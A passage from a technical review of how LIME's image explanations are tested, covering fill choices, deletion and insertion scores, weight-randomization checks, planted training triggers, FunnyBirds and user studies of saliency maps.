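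An explanation that is stable under a new seed may still change under a new segmentation. LILI was slightly less stable than LIME across seeds, but Lindl and colleagues didn't test stability across segmentations. With a grey fill, more superpixels mean more grey edges, while an inpainter can blend the holes into the picture. Generated fills could therefore still be more stable than grey ones when the number of regions changes.

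### Painting the cat back in

If LIME hides a tabby's flank but leaves the head, legs and tail visible, a good inpainter will probably paint a striped flank. The score then barely changes, and the flank's coefficient is close to zero. The black cat example had the same problem, with a fill that took much less computation.

A coefficient near zero is defensible if the rest of the picture implies a striped flank, because the flank then adds little information. But most people who look at a LIME map want to know which pixels the network used. Even if the network relied entirely on the flank's stripes, the map would not show it if the inpainter always restored them.

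Extending the holes makes such a repair less likely, but it also makes each coefficient harder to interpret. With a 5-pixel extension on each side, the hole for a square superpixel 30 pixels wide becomes 40 pixels wide and covers 78% more area. Hiding the cheek then also hides a strip of the eye beside it, so the cheek's coefficient can include some of the eye's effect on the prediction.

Inpainters can also add evidence that wasn't in the original image. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird in a photograph and used DeepFill-v1 to generate the background, it added feathers and beaks. *Object-level Scene Deocclusion* (2024) describes similar failures of Stable Diffusion, a much larger image generator. When used to complete an album partly hidden behind a teddy bear, it could extend the bear, and with the whole bear masked it could add new objects. If an inpainter replaced a sofa with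 a second cat, hiding the sofa would raise the tabby probability, and the sofa would wrongly count as evidence against "tabby". The simplest way to catch this is to look at a few dozen perturbed images.

### Changing the classifier instead

The choice of fill matters less for a network that copes well with missing regions. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random. As patches were removed, it kept its original label far more often than their ordinary ResNet-50, which had trained only with random crops and flips. PyTorch's second version of the weights may also switch to puzzle and maze labels less often, because its training included images with a rectangle erased, but erasing one rectangle is a much milder change than blacking out half the image.

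Jain and colleagues prefer vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them as a set. A user can delete a patch without replacing it with anything. Neither switching to a transformer nor retraining helps to explain an existing ResNet-50, because the explanation would describe a different network.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) correct the network's output without changing the network itself. On brain scans, masking irrelevant areas in black biased a classifier towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. They fitted a linear correction to the class scores to make predictions for masked images match those for complete ones. The correction reduced this bias on medical images, text and tables, while replacing black with the dataset's mean colour gave inconsistent results. For ImageNet's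 1,000 classes, the full correction would have 1,001,000 adjustable parameters, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes. LIME would also explain the corrected scores instead of ResNet-50's own.

All these remedies assume that a model's unusual behaviour on perturbed images is accidental. But a developer can deliberately build a model that behaves differently on such images, so that LIME's explanations misrepresent what the model uses on ordinary photographs.

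## Tests of whether the highlighted regions drive the score

Repeating LIME with a new seed, segmentation or fill shows how much its map changes, but a map can also stay the same because it doesn't depend on the classifier. A program that always highlighted the middle of the picture would be stable, and its maps would often look right because people tend to put the cat there. Only a test that involves the network can show that such a program doesn't explain the network's prediction.

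### Adding and removing regions in order

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two such tests. The deletion test removes pixels from the photograph in order of importance and records the class probability after each step. If the map is good, the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or heavily blurred picture and adds the pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area. With $K$ regions of equal size, and $p_k$ as the probability after $k$ steps, the area is

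$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{p_0}{2} + p_1 + \dots + p_{K-1} + \frac{p_K}{2}\right)$$

For example, a photograph might have five equal regions: the cat's face, flank and tail, a sofa and a wall. The sofa and the wall don't affect the score of the invented network below. Map A ranks the regions in the order listed above, and map B wrongly puts the sofa first.

| Regions added or removed | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B |
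|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Area | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

Map B scores 0.16 worse on each test because it puts the sofa first. Swapping the sofa and the wall at the end of map A would not change its results, since neither region affects the model's score. The size of the coefficients doesn't affect the results either. Map A would get the same results whether LIME gave the face and the flank coefficients of 0.60 and 0.20 or 0.21 and 0.20.

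Ranking the regions at random gives a useful baseline. If the flank alone gives a probability of 0.20, the tail alone 0.05, and the face and tail together 0.55, random orders of the five regions average 0.395 on both tests. The two averages are always equal if both tests use the same fill, because adding regions in a random order produces the same pictures as removing them in a random order. The gap between insertion and deletion scores therefore averages zero for random orders, which makes a map's gap easier to interpret than either score alone.

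The usual tests remove a fixed number of pixels per step, but LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so the order of removal within a superpixel is arbitrary. A large superpixel also takes many steps to remove, so ranking it just ahead of a small one can worsen the test score, even if its coefficient really is slightly higher.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps that pick out a few decisive spots score better on the deletion test, while more spread-out maps score better on insertion because they add secondary evidence early. In one of the paper's comparisons, finer maps improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper prefers deletion because the images in its first steps are still close to the original photograph.

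### LIME's scores beside those of other methods

Bansal and colleagues applied both tests and a localization test to their 1,735 ImageNet photographs. SmoothGrad, one of the other methods, adds random noise to copies of a photograph and averages the gradients of the class score over them. The table gives the ResNet-50 results. The number after each ± is the standard deviation for each photograph when the setting in the second column changes, averaged over the photographs.

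| Method | Setting varied | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Localization error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | random seed | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.18 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.16 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | random seed | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.27 ± 0.19 |
| Sliding patch | patch width, 52 to 54 pixels | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 0.26 ± 0.02 | 0.46 ± 0.12 |
| Sliding patch | patch width, 5 to 53 pixels | 0.48 ± 0.15 | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 0.42 ± 0.28 |
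| SmoothGrad | number of noisy copies | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.04 | 0.26 ± 0.11 |

LIME did best on insertion and deletion. Its spread is directly comparable only with Meaningful Perturbation's, because both come from changing the seed. LIME's spread was the smaller of the two on all three tests.

SmoothGrad scored worst on insertion but located the object best. Its insertion score was slightly below its deletion score, so its order of pixels did no better than a random one if both tests used the same fill. That doesn't mean it picked the wrong part of the picture, because the sign of a gradient shows whether making a pixel brighter would raise the score, and a cat's pixels can therefore end up at both ends of the ranking. For SmoothGrad, the insertion test also adds scattered pixels, which are much harder for a network to recognise than the whole patches of fur it adds for LIME. A fairer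 test would first average SmoothGrad's values within LIME's superpixels.

The scores also depend on the network's confidence. For the ResNet-50 trained to be less sensitive to small pixel changes, LIME's insertion score was only 0.45, but its deletion score was also lower, at 0.14. Halving every probability would halve both scores without changing the quality of the map, so neither score can show which of two networks has the better explanations. Dividing each score by the network's probability for the original photograph would remove part of this effect.

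The scores also depend on the choice of photographs and fill. On ImageNet's validation images, Petsiuk and colleagues got an insertion score of 0.694 and a deletion score of 0.122 for LIME with ResNet-50. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports 0.34 and 0.051 for LIME on 100 ImageNet images. That insertion score is half as high as in the other two experiments, but the deletion score is the best of the three. Most likely, the test conditions kept probabilities lower throughout, which would reduce both scores. Insertion and deletion scores from different papers therefore shouldn't be compared.

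### How RISE differs from LIME

In Petsiuk and colleagues' experiment, their own method, RISE, beat LIME on ResNet-50 with an insertion score of 0.727 and a deletion score of 0.108. Grad-CAM scored 0.677 and 0.123. Like LIME, RISE hides random parts of the picture, but instead of fitting a linear model, it calculates a pixel's importance as the average score of the images in which that pixel is visible.

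RISE scores each region by the model's average output over the masked images that keep that region visible. With a wide bandwidth, LIME's coefficient for the region approaches twice the difference between that average and the average over all the masked images as the number of images grows. The overall average is the same for every region, so with the same masks and fill, and enough images, LIME and RISE would rank the regions in the same order and get identical scores on both tests.

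The difference between LIME's and RISE's scores must come mainly from the masks, the fill and the amount of computation. RISE draws a random seven-by-seven grid, enlarges it smoothly, shifts it randomly and dims the hidden parts to black. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute LIME's weaker maps to its superpixels, which may be right, but they used 8,000 masked images for RISE on ResNet-50 and only 1,000 for LIME. With eight times as many images, LIME's seed noise would have been almost two-thirds smaller.

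### Testing a masking method by masking

The deletion test is circular when applied to LIME. LIME hides regions and ranks them by how much the score changes, and the test then hides them again in that order. If the grey patches themselves distort the network's score, both steps contain the same error.

Suppose a network doesn't use the carpet in ordinary cat photographs, but greying it out makes the picture look like a jigsaw puzzle and cuts the tabby probability from 0.80 to 0.40. Greying out the flank, which the network does use, cuts it only to 0.55. LIME would probably rank the carpet above the flank, and that ranking would score well on the deletion test. Replacing the carpet with a different carpet would leave the probability at 0.80, showing that the ranking was wrong. This could plausibly happen with ResNet-50, since Jain and colleagues found that it often labels partly blacked-out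 photographs as mazes and crossword puzzles.

The deletion test is only partly circular. LIME estimates the average effect of each superpixel with about half of the picture missing, while the deletion test starts from the full photograph and removes superpixels in one particular order. A good score therefore shows that the average effects carry over to that sequence of deletions.

Petsiuk and colleagues recognised that the fill can add false evidence. In their example, a network might call an oval patch on a plain background a balloon. They start the insertion test from a blurred picture, which has no sharp edges, and note that this raised the scores of all methods. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

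A stronger test would use one fill to make the map and a different one to score it, such as mean colour for LIME and generated content for the deletion test. If a map did well only when the two fills matched, it would mostly reflect how the network reacts to that fill.

### Whether a map that finds the cat is right

Localization tests compare the map with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the main object. They need no masking, so they avoid the circularity, but they assume that the network bases its decision on the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that labels a picture of a car on a road "car" because of the road. A map that highlights the road would be faithful, but the test would count it as an error.

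Nobody knows in advance how much an ordinary ResNet-50 relies on the sofa, the basket or the lighting when it predicts "cat". LIME's localization error of 0.30 therefore mixes cases where LIME was wrong with cases where the network used the background. SmoothGrad's lower error doesn't show that it is more faithful. Localization measures plausibility, and it is evidence of faithfulness only when the network is independently known to ignore the background.

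Even then, the test is crude. If one network recognised cats by their faces and another by their stripes, highlighting the flank would count as a success for both, because the flank is inside the box.

### Replacing the network's weights

A faithful map should change when the network changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces the trained weights with random ones, either in one layer at a time or cumulatively until every layer is random, and compares the new map with the original. The paper's simple example is the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient consists of the two weights, so changing them must change a gradient-based explanation.

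LIME's explanations can't be completely independent of the classifier, because LIME computes its coefficients from the network's scores. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran the weight test on VGG-16, another ImageNet network. Several methods that use modified gradients still produced nearly the same map after the weights in the upper layers were randomized. They don't identify LIME as having this fault.

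They report figures for LIME in a related test of explanations for four networks, using the same 190 pictures of clothing for each. One network had learned to recognise clothing, and the other three had learned different tasks.

| Training of the other network | Rank correlation of LIME's maps | SSIM of LIME's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | −0.01 | 0.46 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.18 | 0.72 |
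| ImageNet (VGG-16) | 0.005 | 0.50 |

The ranking depended almost entirely on the network, as it should. But some of the pairs still looked fairly similar, especially in the second row, so a person comparing them by eye could miss the change. The low correlations may be partly noise, since Agarwal and Nguyen found a correlation of only 0.16 between two LIME runs on the same ResNet-50 with 150 superpixels. The weight test therefore needs a comparison with LIME runs that use new seeds on the unchanged network.

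Passing the test does not show that LIME's explanations are correct. A version of LIME that reversed the sign of every coefficient would respond to new weights just as strongly, although all its explanations would be wrong. The display can also hide how little the perturbations affect the output, since LIME would still highlight up to five regions if an untrained network gave every perturbed image nearly the same probability.

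*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on the pictures and the task. If each photograph contains a single object on a plain background, a trained and an untrained network may both produce maps of that object. The paper instead uses pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains a separate network to recognise each one. A good map should highlight the object its network has learned to recognise. This test is more demanding than comparing a trained network with a random one, because the researcher knows which object each map should highlight.

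### Triggers with a known location

Researchers can also plant a cue in the training data, so they know why the network makes a particular prediction. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) stamped small patterns on some ImageNet training images and changed all their labels to the same wrong class, such as "tench", a fish. The trained network classified ordinary photographs normally but usually assigned stamped photographs to the wrong class.

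They ran LIME and six other methods on stamped photographs, drew a rectangle around the area each method highlighted, and used the Jaccard index to measure how closely the rectangle matched the trigger. They also replaced everything inside the rectangle with the corresponding pixels from the unstamped photograph and checked whether the correct label returned. The second measure is especially useful because it needs no artificial fill. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 with one square trigger.

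| Place and width of the trigger | LIME, overlap | LIME, label restored | Sliding patch, overlap | Sliding patch, label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner, 20 pixels | 0.57 | 97% | 0.50 | 93% |
| Corner, 40 pixels | 0.39 | 68% | 0.24 | 34% |
| Corner, 60 pixels | 0.50 | 81% | 0.54 | 92% |
| Random, 20 pixels | 0.31 | 98% | 0.68 | 92% |
| Random, 40 pixels | 0.43 | 98% | 0.20 | 32% |
| Random, 60 pixels | 0.43 | 69% | 0.11 | 15% |

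LIME found small triggers very reliably and large ones less so. The rectangles were small enough for the second measure to be meaningful, whereas a rectangle around the whole picture would restore every label. An overlap of 0.31 with a 20-pixel trigger corresponds to a rectangle of about 1,290 pixels, under 3% of a ResNet-50 input, if the trigger lies entirely inside it.

Averaged over the six rows, LIME restored 85% of the labels, while Grad-CAM and its sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, each restored 88%. When the networks had learned eight triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape, LIME's average on ResNet-50 rose to 96%, the highest of the seven methods. One of those results may come from only seven photographs, since every method's rate is close to a multiple of one seventh.

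Lin and colleagues also mention cases in which LIME missed the trigger completely. One possible reason is that LIME's default fill wouldn't change a plain grey square that formed its own superpixel. This problem was probably rare, since LIME found most of the triggers. The superpixels may have included some of the surroundings, or the implementation may have used another fill.

The preprint *BayLIME* (2020) gives similar figures for two other networks with planted triggers. LIME's average overlap was 0.385 on one and 0.599 on the other, and adding a prior raised these to 0.406 and 0.637.

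These results are encouraging, but a trigger is close to the easiest case for LIME because it decides the label almost alone and fits into one or a few superpixels. The shape detector is a similar case, with a single region getting a coefficient of 1. The evidence for "tabby" is more likely to be spread over the ears, eyes and fur, with each part able to substitute for others.

### Backgrounds and unexpected cues

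Adebayo and colleagues planted a cue that covered most of the picture. They trained a small convolutional network on pictures of dogs in front of a bamboo forest and birds in front of a sky. The network distinguished the two backgrounds with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

One comparison measured how closely each method's maps matched an ideal map that put all the importance on the background. LIME's average SSIM was 0.59. Most of the other methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and a map of random noise scored almost zero. A second comparison gave LIME 0.88, but it weighted the ideal map by the method's own explanation of the background alone, so the score partly measured how consistent the method's explanations were with each other. One gradient method scored 0.98 on the second comparison and only 0.075 on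 the first.

In all these experiments the researchers knew what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) finds that explanation methods often reveal a cue that someone already suspects but have trouble with an unexpected one. For example, someone unaware of the identification codes on scanned documents might never notice that LIME had ranked them highly. A user who suspects that a network relies on a watermark can check the coefficient of the region containing it, which is far easier than scanning five highlighted patches for something odd.

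In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues modified datasets so that they knew which features a model had to use. They tested three kinds of explanation, including saliency maps, and found several deficiencies. They recommend testing new methods against known answers before deploying them. Their co-author Ribeiro was also first author on the LIME paper.

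### Birds with removable parts

A single planted trigger can't test how well LIME handles evidence spread over several parts of an animal. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) makes such a test possible with a dataset of computer-drawn birds from 50 species, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The researchers could remove a part by redrawing the scene without it, which leaves no grey patch. They also removed random parts from half of the training images so that the networks would be familiar with incomplete birds.

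For LIME, a part counted as important if enough of its pixels were highlighted. The table gives four results for ResNet-50, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

| Method | Marks enough parts to identify the species | Same label with only the marked parts | Different label without the marked parts | Leaves irrelevant parts unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
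| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

In 94% of the test images, the parts that LIME marked were enough to keep the network's label, and the result can't be due to an unnatural fill. This is some of the best evidence in LIME's favour. LIME also did much better than RISE here, although RISE did better on the insertion and deletion tests. The birds' parts are small, with crisp borders that suit superpixels better than RISE's coarse grid.

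LIME did less well in the last column, marking on average 22% of the parts and background objects that had almost no effect on the network. Hesse and colleagues set the threshold for counting a part as important to a value that balances completeness against false marks, which probably makes every method look somewhat better than it would in ordinary use.

FunnyBirds gives LIME zero for ranking the parts correctly and zero for distinguishing between classes, but neither score was measured. Hesse and colleagues treated LIME's output as a picture of highlighted and unhighlighted pixels, which contains no ranking, although the LIME package does provide a coefficient for each region.

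The other methods' results suggest that ranking parts by importance is hard. The ranking score is $(1 + \rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation between a part's importance in the map and the drop in the class score when only that part is removed. RISE scored 0.56 on ResNet-50 and integrated gradients 0.59, so their correlations were only 0.12 and 0.18. LIME's coefficients might do little better, because they average over pictures with many regions hidden, while this test removes a single part from a complete bird.

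### Two regions that matter only together

Every test of a ranking relies on the assumption that each region has its own importance. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a linear model may not represent a sufficiently complex network faithfully. The table shows why, using a photograph with two regions, the face and the stripes. It lists the probability of "tabby" from three invented networks when each region is visible or hidden.

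| | Effects add up | Needs both regions | Both together suggest "tiger cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither visible | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Face only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Stripes only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Both visible | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Coefficient of each region | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Surrogate's R² | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

LIME gives the first two networks identical coefficients, although in the second, neither region has any effect on its own. In the third, hiding either region in the full photograph raises the tabby probability from 0.10 to 0.50. LIME still gives both regions coefficients of zero, because each raises the probability when the other is hidden and lowers it by the same amount when the other is visible.

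A low R² is a warning that something like this may be happening, but it doesn't show which regions are involved. The interaction between two regions $a$ and $b$ is

$$I_{ab} = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{only } a) - f(\text{only } b) + f(\text{neither})$$

with the rest of the picture unchanged. It is 0 for the first network, 0.80 for the second and −0.80 for the third.

Adding every pair to the surrogate isn't practical, because fifty superpixels form 1,225 pairs, more than the 1,000 images in a default run. But the user can check the pairs among the five highlighted regions in the original photograph with 16 images: the photograph itself, five versions with one region hidden and ten with two hidden. As with any masking test, the result depends on the fill. This check would miss the third network's regions, since a coefficient of zero would keep them out of the top five.

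### Where the evidence is, and what it is

Even a perfectly faithful map shows only where the evidence lies, because LIME replaces a region's shape, texture and colour all at once.

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People saw a cat, but ResNet-50 labelled the picture an Indian elephant. Networks trained on ImageNet usually followed the texture in such pictures, and many researchers concluded that these networks recognise objects mainly by texture. If so, a highlighted ear would probably mean that the network had responded to the fur's texture rather than the ear's shape.

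But a test in which two cues conflict shows only which one is stronger. Suppose the cat's shape adds 3 to the cat score and the elephant-skin texture adds 4 to the elephant score. Between those two classes, softmax gives the elephant a probability of 0.73. The network would favor the elephant in every picture of this kind, even though shape contributes almost as much as texture. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, where the two cues agree, the network would use both.

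In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weaken one cue at a time (shape, texture or colour) instead of setting cues against each other, and measure how much performance drops. They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, which for a cat could mean the point of an ear or the outline of an eye. Modern training methods and newer architectures reduce this reliance considerably, so PyTorch's two sets of ResNet-50 weights might differ in how much they rely on local shape. Models for medical images depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

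If local shape matters most, LIME's default fill becomes a bigger problem because it leaves outlines behind. The network may still respond to a flat, ear-shaped patch, and the ear's coefficient would then be too small.

Two networks can also learn different labels for the same picture while their explanation maps appear to highlight the same area. Adebayo and colleagues trained one network with the correct label for a picture of a bird or dog and another with the wrong label. For every method they tested, the two networks' maps looked alike, with average SSIM values between 0.73 and 0.99.

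To learn more about a highlighted region, the user has to change one of its properties at a time. The probabilities here are invented, and the example region is a tabby's flank.

| Change to the flank | Probability of "tabby" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Colour removed | 0.78 |
| Fine texture smoothed, stripes kept | 0.74 |
| Small tiles shuffled | 0.45 |
| Mean colour | 0.40 |

In this case the arrangement of the stripes matters far more than their colour or the fine detail of the fur. Shuffling the tiles also creates new edges, which could lower the score by themselves. Shuffling an equal area of carpet in the same photograph would give a rough estimate of that effect.

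## Studies of people who use the explanations

Even a faithful map is of little use if the person looking at it draws the wrong conclusion, and insertion and deletion scores don't measure whether people do. Müller (2024), in *How explainable AI affects human performance*, reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps and notes that automated scores typically disagree with the results of such studies.

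### The husky and the wolf

In the best-known experiment, from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

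The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They looked at ten predictions, all correct except for a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". They said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had identified the snow or the background.

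| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Only two of the 27 students didn't mention the snow afterwards, so at least 13 of the 15 who had missed it before must have mentioned it then. If students were equally likely to change their answers in either direction, a shift this large would happen in at most about one experiment in 400. The fall in trust is less certain, because the same calculation gives a chance between one in 64 and one in 11, depending on how many students gained trust.

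A bigger problem than chance is that every student saw the photographs twice, and by the second time had already spent a while wondering how the classifier worked. Some might have noticed the snow on a second look without any explanation. A comparison group that saw the photographs twice without maps, or with randomly highlighted regions, would have shown how many.

The experiment also included only a bad classifier. A map that made people distrust every classifier would have lowered trust as much, so the result doesn't show that LIME helps people tell good classifiers from bad ones. And snow is an easy cue to recognise, because it fills large regions and has a common name. The experiment does show that people with some training can read a LIME map well enough to name a conspicuous cue.

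In a later talk, reported by the University of California, Irvine, Singh, one of LIME's inventors, described the classifier as one that a student had built in a few hours and that seemed to work at first. According to the paper, however, the researchers made it bad on purpose. The difference matters because an accidental discovery would be evidence that LIME reveals faults nobody expected.

The same paper has a better-controlled experiment on text. Crowd workers chose between two classifiers of posts about atheism and Christianity. The one with the higher test accuracy (94.0% against 88.6%) was worse on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy alone would have picked the wrong one. With 100 people per condition, most picked the better classifier, and they did so more often with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one.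 This result may not carry over to photographs, because readers can see exactly what the evidence is from a highlighted word but not from a highlighted patch of fur.

### Larger experiments with other maps

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,150 online participants that includes the comparisons missing in 2016. Participants studied five examples of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its output for seven new photographs. With the examples, some saw explanations, some saw uninformative maps and some saw no maps. One of the datasets again had huskies and wolves with a planted bias. The uninformative maps made people worse at predicting the classifier's output than no maps at all, which is a reason to worry about LIME maps that are mostly noise.

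Müller describes what appears to be the same series of experiments. Saliency maps helped people predict the outputs of the biased classifier and of another that separated two very similar kinds of leaf, but not those of a classifier that kept confusing two similar species of fox.

In the review, 47 studies compared showing people maps with showing them none. Of these, 26 reported benefits, 33 reported null effects and 14 reported harm (one study can report several outcomes). Most of the variation seems to depend on the task people were given.

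| Task | Usual effect of showing saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Notice that a classifier relies on a wrong cue | Helpful, with the most consistent evidence |
| Learn which details a classifier uses to separate similar classes | Helpful in both studies |
| Understand why a classifier confuses similar classes | No help in three studies, and sometimes harm |
| Classify everyday pictures with the classifier's help | No convincing benefit |

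The third row is discouraging for anyone explaining a cat photograph. A network that gives similar scores to "tabby" and "tiger cat" is much like one that confuses two foxes. LIME may well highlight the same striped flank for both labels, and the user then learns nothing about why one scored higher.

Müller also found that maps can make people agree with a classifier when it is wrong. When the highlighted area looks informative, people tend to infer that the prediction is correct. Some evidence suggests that easier-to-use maps make people copy more of the classifier's errors. Professional developers sometimes stop looking for faults once a few maps seem to confirm the first one they suspected.

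In two of the reviewed studies, people who saw saliency maps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier for sale and more likely to recommend a normal one. The husky experiment lacked this comparison. The results favour the maps, although participants still didn't fully reject the biased classifier.

These findings apply only indirectly to LIME, since just seven of the 68 studies (10.3%) used it, compared with 57.4% that used Grad-CAM. Only about half of the studies reported any statistical analysis.

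### Small experiments with LIME's own maps

Schuessler and Weiß (2019), in *Minimalistic Explanations*, showed 20 people only the regions that LIME or a person had selected, and asked them to name the object. Participants succeeded 75.64% of the time when the explained decision was correct and 18.52% when it was not. So a few regions are often enough for a person to recognise a cat, although the network may have used different features of those regions.

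Participants gave 79% higher trust ratings to regions selected by a person. The person chose those regions without using the network, so they contain no information about it. This is perhaps the clearest sign that people's trust in an explanation is a poor measure of its faithfulness.

*MorphoSHAP* (2026) used the same task to compare four methods, none of which was LIME. Its 43 participants each named objects in 20 partly masked pictures with the help of heat maps.

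A pilot study in *LIMEtree* (2020) tested understanding more directly. Participants saw pictures with three segments, each containing one object such as a cat, a dog or a ball, and answered questions about how the segments affected the prediction. LIMEtree replaces LIME's linear model with a decision tree that covers several classes at once, and it helped people answer 25% more questions correctly than LIME did. Yet every participant had found LIME easy or very easy to use, which suggests that they were overconfident. The test pictures were much simpler than real photographs, which have dozens of segments.

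Other studies only collected opinions. Tan and colleagues asked ten people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well explanations of correct predictions matched their intuition. LIME averaged 2.96 and their own method, GLIME, averaged 3.37. Another part of the study, also with ten people, asked how much the explanations helped to identify the model's errors. LIME averaged 2.33 and GLIME 3.42. Neither part tested whether people could actually find or predict an error. If Tan and colleagues used the same badly matched kernel as in their stability tests, the LIME maps would also have been much noisier than those from the LIME package.

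In Hryniewska and colleagues' study of hand-drawn regions, participants who knew LIME better rated its automatic superpixels lower. The study had 20 participants, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the experiments in which the choice of regions changed the explanation.

There is therefore little direct evidence for image LIME. Most of it comes from experiments that used small samples, planted cues or ratings, and none tested whether people can use a LIME map to find out why ResNet-50 gave a photograph a particular cat label.

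### Several maps of one prediction

A careful user who changes the seed, the segmentation or the fill will get several maps that disagree, and few studies have examined how people respond to the disagreement.

In the rating study by Knab and colleagues, crowd workers saw a photograph beside five LIME maps of the same prediction, each made with a different segmentation and showing only positive regions. They rated the quality of each map, and maps with object-shaped regions scored highest. The study didn't test what the workers concluded about the classifier. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) describes a similar study, run in 2025, with seven maps per artwork, none of them from LIME. Participants marked the relevant areas themselves before ranking the maps, so the ranking measured plausibility.

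Showing the maps together does have an advantage. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) tested ways of drawing Grad-CAM maps for ResNet-50. In early trials that showed one display at a time, answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order. A person's rating of a single LIME map may therefore partly reflect the map they saw before it.

Studies outside image classification suggest that extra explanations don't reliably correct a misreading. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people who examined loan predictions on a dashboard with several kinds of explanation often settled on one they found intuitive and interpreted the rest to fit it. Some disregarded explanations that conflicted with what they already believed. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) found that most participants leaned towards one of two conflicting explanations,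 while a few became less confident, which would often be the right response to an unstable LIME map.

Specialists don't seem to have a much better way to choose between explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method for a prediction, and 21 had often found that explanations disagreed. In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. About a third of their reasons for preferring one explanation concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition.

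The study's most quoted figure, that 86% of practitioners used arbitrary rules or didn't know how to resolve disagreements, comes from the 14 participants who reported meeting the problem in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear method and two proposed a measure such as faithfulness. The exact percentage means little with so few people, but there is no sign that the problem has gone away. *XALIGN* (2026) cites the study as evidence that users lack good ways to understand disagreements, and argues for treating disagreements as a source of insight.

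Agreement between explanation methods can also mislead. Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 on images between LIME and KernelSHAP, a related method that also hides superpixels. Like LIME's overlap with integrated gradients, this is weak evidence that either method is right, because both rely on the same kind of regions.

### How researchers evaluate new versions of LIME

The literature gives users little help in choosing a version of LIME. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the variants and sorts the problems they address into five groups: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. Of the 48 variants in its main table, 20 address stability, which makes instability one of the most widely recognised problems with LIME.

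Half of the methods in the survey had no public code. Many papers compared their variant only with standard LIME, and those that included other variants often used S-LIME or BayLIME because the code for those two was available. A paper can therefore show an improvement over standard LIME without showing that its method is better than other variants. Authors also tended to pick measures that supported their claims.

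The user studies also had no common standard. Sample sizes varied, and some participants worked with explanations while others only chose the one they liked best. The survey covers published methods, so it doesn't show how ordinary users run LIME or how often they check its results. But Knab and colleagues point out that people outside research benefit little from improvements they can't download.

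### What the highlighted picture leaves out

Most of these 48 variants change only how LIME computes an explanation. Only 12 change how it is displayed, although according to the survey, the usual static picture may omit properties that people need to interpret it.

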